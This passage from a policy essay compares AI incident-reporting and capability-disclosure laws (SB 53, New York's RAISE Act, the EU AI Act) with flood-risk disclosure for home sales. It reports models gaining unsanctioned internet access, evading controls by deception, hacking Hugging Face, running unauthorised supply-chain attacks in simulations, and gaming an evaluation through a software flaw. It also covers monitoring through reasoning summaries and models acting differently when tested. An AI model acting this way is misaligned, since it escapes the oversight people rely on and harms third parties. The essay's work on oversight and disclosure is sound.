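For a big company, the penalty could easily be smaller than the cost of reporting. Suppose a developer thinks that a report has a 2% chance of leaking and costing it $100 million in lost business. The expected cost is $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for one violation, so on these figures alone staying silent would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out. Sellers in New York City made a similar calculation when they paid $500 instead of filling in the disclosure form. But a developer has more reason than a home seller to worry about its reputation, because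 customers may forgive an accident more readily than a cover-up.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an event counted as a safety incident if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways, even if it caused no harm. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it. The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

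OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a public letter in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". Critics say flood maps also create a false sense of security. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and SB 53 drew on their report.

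The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, shows that the new bill still covered much of what SB 1047 had covered. The committee's September analysis lists what legislators cut afterwards.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the September 2025 cuts | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Report if this raises the risk of critical harm | Report | Report only if it leads to death or injury |
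| Loss of control of a model | Report if the model acts on its own and this raises the risk | Report if it causes death, injury or damage to property or finances | Report only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Report if controls critically fail and this raises the risk | Report, unless a test was designed to provoke it | Report only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
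| Normal deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 1047's percentages applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with $100 million of training compute, roughly the smallest it covered, they come to $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, and the bill voided contract terms that pushed a developer's liability onto its customers. (The table leaves out large-scale harm, which had to be reported under both versions of SB 53.)

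According to the committee's September analysis, legislators made these cuts "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also moved developers' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally from public documents to confidential summaries, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Neither source identifies which company or group wanted each cut. However, the final law also requires developers with little revenue to report incidents, which the version the committee approved in July did not.

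### What the companies argued

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they accepted the goal of safe AI but called several of the bill's terms unreasonable.

They argued that the 15-day deadline was too rigid because a company might not know all the facts by then. This would be a serious problem if the report had to explain what went wrong, but a developer only has to describe the event briefly and can amend the report later. They also called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. The $1 million is a maximum that depends on severity, so the fine for a late form should be much smaller. A correction period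 would make sense for a missing date, but if it also covered unreported incidents, a company could wait to file until the state caught it.

The trade groups had a better point about security. A state office that collects descriptions of how models evaded their controls is an attractive target for hackers and foreign governments. This is a good reason to protect the reports and delay publishing technical details, but a weaker reason to tell the state less, because the weaknesses are just as dangerous when only the developer knows about them.

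They also warned that small companies can build risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That is an argument for covering more companies, but legislators responded to the opposition as a whole by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It wrote in a letter that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and that without such a law, competition could push them to cut back on safety and disclosure. Careful estate agents had a similar reason to want compulsory seller disclosure forms. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

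A company that already publishes safety documents gives up little by supporting a law that requires them, so Anthropic's endorsement is not strong evidence that SB 53 requires enough. Anthropic praised the bill for following the principle of "trust but verify", which the governor's experts had endorsed. But legislators had just removed the requirement for outside audits, which would have provided much of the verification.

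### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended by New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, it uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when a developer decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by delaying the decision. As in California, the deadline is 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

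New York will also exempt the reports from public-records requests, and its first anonymised yearly summary of them is due in 2028. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher. Its definition of an incident resembled SB 1047's, so an event could count if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency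 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to use much of California's wording but keep several of New York's provisions. She signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026. The New York Times reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version while still asking for a federal law.

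New York therefore dropped most near-miss reporting and cut the maximum penalty by 90%, but kept the short deadline. It also gave its financial regulator broad power to write rules, which may let the regulator tighten reporting without a new statute. The regulator has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with two others.

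The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly than the American laws define theirs, but it too depends mainly on actual harm. An AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

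Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. A single death qualifies, as does serious property damage, even far below $1 billion. Providers must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and other serious incidents within 15 days. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

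Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can meet this duty. It uses Article 73's deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including cases where the model copies its own weights out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act.

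### The campaign for one national rule

The National Association of Realtors wanted states to decide on flood disclosure and opposed a single federal form. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, asked the White House in March 2025 for federal law to override state rules on frontier AI, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would be costly and slow American companies down. In August 2025, OpenAI also asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with the federal government.

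The companies have a reasonable case about cost. A home seller deals with one state's form, but an AI developer offers the same model in all 50 states. A developer that discovers an incident in January 2027 could have 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California. However, the two states define an incident the same way and ask for almost the same information, so filing twice should add little work. The cost would grow if states adopted different definitions.

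The difference may also have arisen because estate agents had already won state laws that protected them, and a federal form threatened those protections. States were passing new laws for AI developers, while Congress had passed nothing similar. Developers would therefore have fewer obligations if Congress overrode the states without setting strong rules of its own.

Anthropic took a middle position. It told California's legislators that frontier AI safety was ideally a federal matter, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress was considering in June 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

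The campaign continued after that vote. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants a national framework. It chose Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as an early target when he ran for Congress.

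The state laws contain a limited version of what the companies wanted. California can designate a federal standard whose incident reporting is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer can then comply by following that standard. The federal standard doesn't have to require developers to report anything to California. New York has a similar provision but requires the developer to send it copies of the federal reports. Another of the September changes to SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

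Members of Congress had put forward three major frontier AI proposals by December 4, 2026, and none of them would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the government would learn about problems and in who would pay for them:

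- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up federal evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would see information before release, but an accident during training could come earlier.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

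The SAFE AI Act would change developers' incentives most. Evaluators inside the company could learn of an incident even if nobody filed a report, and a company like Hugging Face would have a clearer claim for its losses. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Liability can also make a company more reluctant to write down what went wrong, as it made some home sellers reluctant to fill in a disclosure form. The liability rule would therefore work better with the evaluators than alone.

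### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

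Assume that the model's internet access hurt nobody and damaged nothing. Whether OpenAI would have had to report it then depends on the definition:

| Rule | Would OpenAI have to report it? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Only if the model deceived OpenAI to evade controls and this showed materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same test as SB 53 | 72 hours |
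| EU definition of a serious incident | No | None |
| EU code's category for security breaches | Only if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| SB 53 before the September 2025 cuts | Only if the model deceived OpenAI | 15 days |
| SB 1047 | Probably, as a critical failure of controls, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |

If an engineer misconfigured a network and the model reached the internet through an ordinary request for a software package, the incident is not reportable under SB 53, because there was no deception. If the model instead found a forbidden route and disguised its traffic as something permitted, the incident may be reportable. But OpenAI would have to decide whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company could easily argue that "limited" access did not.

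The misconfigured network could still be the more useful case to report. A disguised request is evidence about one model, while the same network mistake could expose every model OpenAI trains, and other companies may have made it too.

The pause lasted 11 days, which suggests that OpenAI took the event seriously. But treating a pause as proof that an incident was reportable wouldn't be sensible, because it would give developers a reason to keep training instead of pausing.

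California might still have received some information about the event. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and because they cover assessments, they may not include a particular failure. The public knows about the September event because OpenAI chose to publish it.

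Near misses are worth reporting because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose five developers each have ten containment failures a year, and one failure in 100 injures somebody. A rule that covers only failures that cause injury would produce one report every two years on average, while a rule that covers all failures would produce 50 a year. The broader rule could reveal a shared weakness before it hurt anyone.

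A near-miss rule can be too vague. "Increased risk" is hard to measure, so companies might report every odd output or nothing at all, depending on how cautious their lawyers are. Hochul's complaint about specificity was fair to that extent. Legislators could avoid much of the problem by listing observable events, such as a model connecting to a network that its developer had barred it from using.

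Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely track them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The hack that California's law didn't cover

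The Hugging Face hack was more than a near miss, because OpenAI's models broke into another company. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 still didn't cover it, and that Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. A hack that injures nobody doesn't meet the third clause, and one that does less than $1 billion of damage doesn't meet the natural reading of the second.

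The July 2025 draft might well have covered the hack. Under that version, loss of control was reportable if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, and Hugging Face presumably had to spend money investigating and repairing the break-in. Legislators removed that wording in September 2025, which may have determined whether OpenAI had to report the hack a year later.

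OpenAI then said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Estate agents also began to campaign for disclosure soon after an expensive embarrassment, the *Easton* judgment of 1984. But *Easton* made it costly for any agent in California to stay silent, while OpenAI's hack was already public, so the company had little to lose by supporting a rule for future incidents. It might even gain, since a wider rule would also make its rivals report their failures.

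### What has been reported so far

There is little official evidence of how well the new rules work. In May 2026, Cal OES's page about its reporting portal gave no count of reports, and the first yearly summary won't come until 2027. A low number in that summary could mean that the models were safe, that developers weren't reporting, or that the definition of a reportable incident excluded most of what went wrong. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials spot patterns but wouldn't give the public any more information.

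The best evidence comes from an older rule that requires companies selling securities to the American public to disclose material risks in their filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings covered the harms that companies' AI systems caused.

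The study used 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two language models, with checks by human coders, sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. In 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. For these, the study checked whether the company's filings had mentioned the incident's type of risk.

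| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Whether the filings disclosed a risk depended heavily on who bore the harm. They disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of risk but not the second.

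Companies could have scored better on system failures just because they warn about them more often. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 29% of the harms to society, but they actually did so for 1%. Companies seem to leave these harms out because they rarely lead to a lawsuit or lost sales. The people affected still need to know about them, even if investors may not.

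The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. An incident counts as disclosed here if a filing mentioned the general type of risk, much as a seller might write that houses near rivers sometimes flood. A company that listed all 24 types would score 100% without reporting a single incident, so the drop may overstate the improvement. Something similar may have happened with cybersecurity. After regulators issued guidance in 2011, firms began to disclose the risk whatever their exposure, and their warnings became a worse guide to later breaches.

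Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). When a risk they had already warned about caused harm, they left the warning unchanged 45% of the time and otherwise usually made only general edits. After one such incident, Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the harm had already happened.

These figures don't show that the companies broke the law, because a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Alphabet's size. They also provide little information about the developers that SB 53 was mainly written for. The study left out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private, although OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Anthropic has since filed a share prospectus, so future studies may be able to include it.

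## What AI developers disclose about what their models can do

AI developers publish far more about what their models can do than about what has gone wrong with them. Most of the information about capabilities appears in system cards, which developers release with a model to report their tests of its abilities, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them itself and writes up the results. It also decides what score counts as dangerous, and nobody else has to agree with that threshold.

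A company could set that line too high for its models to reach, but OpenAI, at least, has not always done so. When it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it announced that the model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level above "High" in its own rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), those rules required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that didn't comply. However, a danger rating also promotes a model by showing how capable it is, so disclosing one may hurt a company less than it seems.

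### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves open

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires more disclosure about capabilities than about incidents, for which its rules mostly cover cases where someone gets hurt. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities. When any frontier developer releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one, it must publish a transparency report that lists basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

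| Subject | What a large developer must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Publish how it defines and assesses them | Where to set them |
| Tests | Summarise its risk assessments and their results | Which tests to run and how hard they are |
| Outside evaluators | Report how far they were involved | Whom to invite and how much access to give |
| Release | Explain how it reviews risks before releasing a model | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
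| Secrets | Describe and justify redactions as far as it safely can | What to redact in the first place |

The company can also change a threshold. Suppose its framework treats a score of 60% as dangerous and a new model scores 62%. The company could raise the threshold to 65% and would have 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. Outsiders could at least see the change and object to it, which they couldn't do if the threshold were secret.

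The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter developers from misreporting bad results, but it does much less to stop them from skipping tests.

A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. For models it keeps internal, it gives the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments.

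The experts whom Governor Newsom consulted before SB 53 had wanted more checking. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including testing before release. It recommended combining published information with third-party evaluations and giving the evaluators legal protection.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

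OpenAI rates its models on three kinds of danger: biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

A High rating in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so its four tests ask the model to troubleshoot experiments. Outside groups supplied some of the questions, but OpenAI ran the tests and set the danger thresholds. Three of the thresholds are roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reached. For the fourth, a test of hands-on knowledge, OpenAI used the score that experts get as a group when their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer.

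| Test | Danger line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments (322 questions) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on lab knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions. A model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly, and somebody who got around the safeguards could extract the answer. OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on how many questions the model could answer correctly.

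On the hands-on test, whether Astra crosses the 80% line depends on how refusals are counted. It scores 90% if they count as correct and 63% if they count as wrong. Those scores are equivalent to 54 and 38 correct answers out of 60, so the model refused about 16 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, leaves refusals out of its own scores. By that method Astra would have 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, which also crosses the line. OpenAI used the most cautious method, counting refusals as correct, but SB 53 would not have stopped it from using the least cautious, counting them as wrong.

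Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Some of the thresholds are less precise than they look. Only 12 experts took the test on unpublished protocols, so the score of the best fifth depends on two or three people. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to show differences between models, and may retire them.

To reach Critical in biology, a model would have to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests for this level, but OpenAI calls those thresholds preliminary. For the three new tests, OpenAI relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

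In the fourth test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. The score measures how closely the predicted ranking matches laboratory results, with 1 for a perfect match. Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529, both below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. OpenAI may have good reasons for choosing 0.600, but both models would have crossed a threshold of 0.500, so the result can depend on where the company sets it.

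A developer could also avoid an awkward result by replacing the test. OpenAI dropped two of its three earlier tests for Critical biology, but apparently not for that reason, since Astra scored well below the danger line on both. It scored 0% on one test, against a line of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a line of 90%. OpenAI published both scores a final time and explained that it had found a flaw, which let some earlier versions of the model work out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software.

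The cybersecurity results were much less reassuring. Astra got the full score on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI warned that the model might be remembering old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. So OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cut-off. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

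OpenAI gave no details of those two flaws in the card and said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Withholding the details is easy to defend, since publishing them could help attackers before a fix was ready. Keeping test questions private is also sensible, because future models could otherwise learn the answers in training. OpenAI's lack of detail about its training data is harder to defend on safety grounds. It describes the data as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

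### What outside testers found

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's ratings, which were again Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests that help determine a rating separately from "additional informational assessments". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the biology tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Developers can reasonably try out a new test before relying on it, but if the test stays exploratory, a model can do extremely well on it without triggering any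 safeguard.

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It received access on October 26 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone get around the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, while earlier models had refused all of them.

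OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused every request throughout. The gap would have mattered if someone had bypassed the filters, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model, even though no auditor had the power to block the release.

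Other outside results came out only after the model's public release. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it with the cyber safeguards disabled, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model broke in on all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

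Thesis9 also points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI published its results on December 1, two weeks after the release. The results support OpenAI's Critical rating and give a company's security staff a much better idea of what the rating means.

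Outside testers and OpenAI have disagreed more about how models behave than about what they can do. OpenAI reported in its September card that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in simulated coding work, while the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unauthorised attacks than with earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be right, because a hacking exercise gives a model more opportunities to attack than ordinary coding does. But someone who read only OpenAI's card would have seen only the more reassuring result.

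The quality of outside testing also depends on the access the developer gives. AISI examined whether people could monitor GPT-6 Astra by reading its reasoning, but had limited time and could not complete the tests with longer tasks. In some long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. OpenAI disclosed these limitations in its own system card. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is a problem for every evaluator.

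### Transparency scores and OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI appears fairly open from its system cards, but developers vary widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates how much companies publish about their models. The average score in its 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using the models.

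Some of the fall may reflect changes in the index, which added new questions and companies. The index also came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped. A company can score high by publishing a lot, even if nobody has checked what it published. Governments are not well placed to do that checking. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. They want countries to coordinate their model tests so that the results are comparable.

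On November 22, 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published the record of its models' pretraining loss, which is more useful for this purpose than another rating. The post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured how badly the models predict text they haven't seen, using OpenAI's own computer code as the text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, the loss for that piece is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over all pieces. A model that always gives the correct piece a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69. At 60%, the loss is about 0.51.

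METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the record to calculate how fast the models were improving. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) found that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

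An outside group could calculate a rate of progress because OpenAI had released a series of measurements. A pass-or-fail rating such as "below High" can't be used to calculate that rate, and it can stay the same for months while the model improves quickly. A public record of scores would also show how close each new model was to the next threshold.

The loss record is of limited use as a warning, though. A lower loss usually goes with a more capable model, but no one can tell from the loss whether the model has become better at designing viruses or at fixing spreadsheets. Because the loss is measured on OpenAI's own code, outsiders can't easily compare the company with its rivals. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish the record, which shows rapid progress, and it could stop publishing if the numbers became embarrassing.

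### When disclosure could help an attacker

The strongest case for keeping capability findings secret comes from cryptography. In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found, while testing unreleased models, that some widely used internet cryptography is weaker than people had thought. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. On December 5 they said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses existed but were not an immediate threat to the public.

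Because these weaknesses are in the mathematics, the people who rely on it have to switch to something else, whereas the maintainer of ordinary software can fix a flaw, often before anyone else hears about it. The companies said the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected, and urged everyone to move to them sooner. They are also moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical ones earlier, instead of several years from now.

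Banks and software companies can act on that advice without knowing the attack method, which is mainly what a hacker would want. Withholding it therefore does defenders little harm, at least for now. Anthropic had been more open about two earlier attacks, which posed less risk because they affected no system in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

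Secrecy has drawbacks even in the December case. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the statement does not name the affected cryptography and that a week of conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so nobody outside the companies and the government can check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Rivals might learn something from the dates about how quickly the models are progressing, but the dates would help an attacker much less than the method would.

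The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked the companies to pause the research, but they did not announce a halt. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she reasoned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in support of continuing their work.

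Her argument also implies that secrecy helps only for a limited time. If a hostile government would take a year to find the same weakness, keeping the method secret protects only those who switch within that year. The public warning is therefore at least as important as the secrecy. SB 53 would not have required a transparency report here because the models were unreleased. California might have received a confidential summary if the companies had assessed the findings as a catastrophic risk from internal use.

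The cryptography case doesn't justify withholding everything that a company labels sensitive. Knowing that a model scored 56% on a virology test, or that an outside tester ran out of time, would help an attacker very little. Developers can usually publish information like this and keep the test questions and answers private.

### Auditors that the companies hire

The main proposed remedy is outside auditors. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. These steps implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

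The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. This order may be only a matter of scheduling, because an auditor can start by learning how the company works. But a company could pick a firm whose methods it likes and then argue that the standards should allow those methods.

Audits would still improve on system cards alone. An auditor could check that OpenAI ran the tests it reported, scored refusals as it said and didn't leave out a worse result. It could also examine models that a company uses internally but hasn't released, like those that found the cryptographic weaknesses. Outside testers who get a few weeks with a nearly finished model can't do most of this.

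The problem is that the company hires the auditor and can presumably replace it. There are only six buyers under the accord. A specialist firm that audits two of them for similar fees would lose half of that income if either left, so it would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with both. Appraisers in South Carolina usually valued houses at or above the agreed price, and the firms that sold California's hazard reports had little reason to compete on accuracy.

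Neither example shows that AI auditors will be dishonest. Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances, and investors still find those audits useful. But US law makes the board's audit committee, not the managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditors, and a separate oversight body inspects their work. AI auditing needs something similar. A government body could assign auditors from an approved list and collect their fees from the companies, so that auditors wouldn't lose clients for writing critical reports. Appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years would be a weaker protection, but easier to arrange.

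The scope of the audit matters as much as who pays for it. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a developer with a very high danger threshold could pass easily. Auditors would also need to ask whether 0.600 was a sensible threshold for the gene-therapy virus test, not just whether 0.528 was below it, and they would need permission to publish an answer the company didn't like. SecureBio has an advantage here because it published its own account of the refusal problem, including the 2.1% figure, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

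## Where the flood comparison holds and where it fails

The flood record is a better guide to how AI companies will respond to a reporting rule than to how much the rule will help. Home sellers and AI developers can both lose money by revealing a danger, so both have reason to stay silent or seek protection from lawsuits. But flood disclosure seems to have helped mostly by letting people choose a safer house, and many of the people AI could harm have no similar way to avoid the risk.

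### Who knows, and who gets hurt

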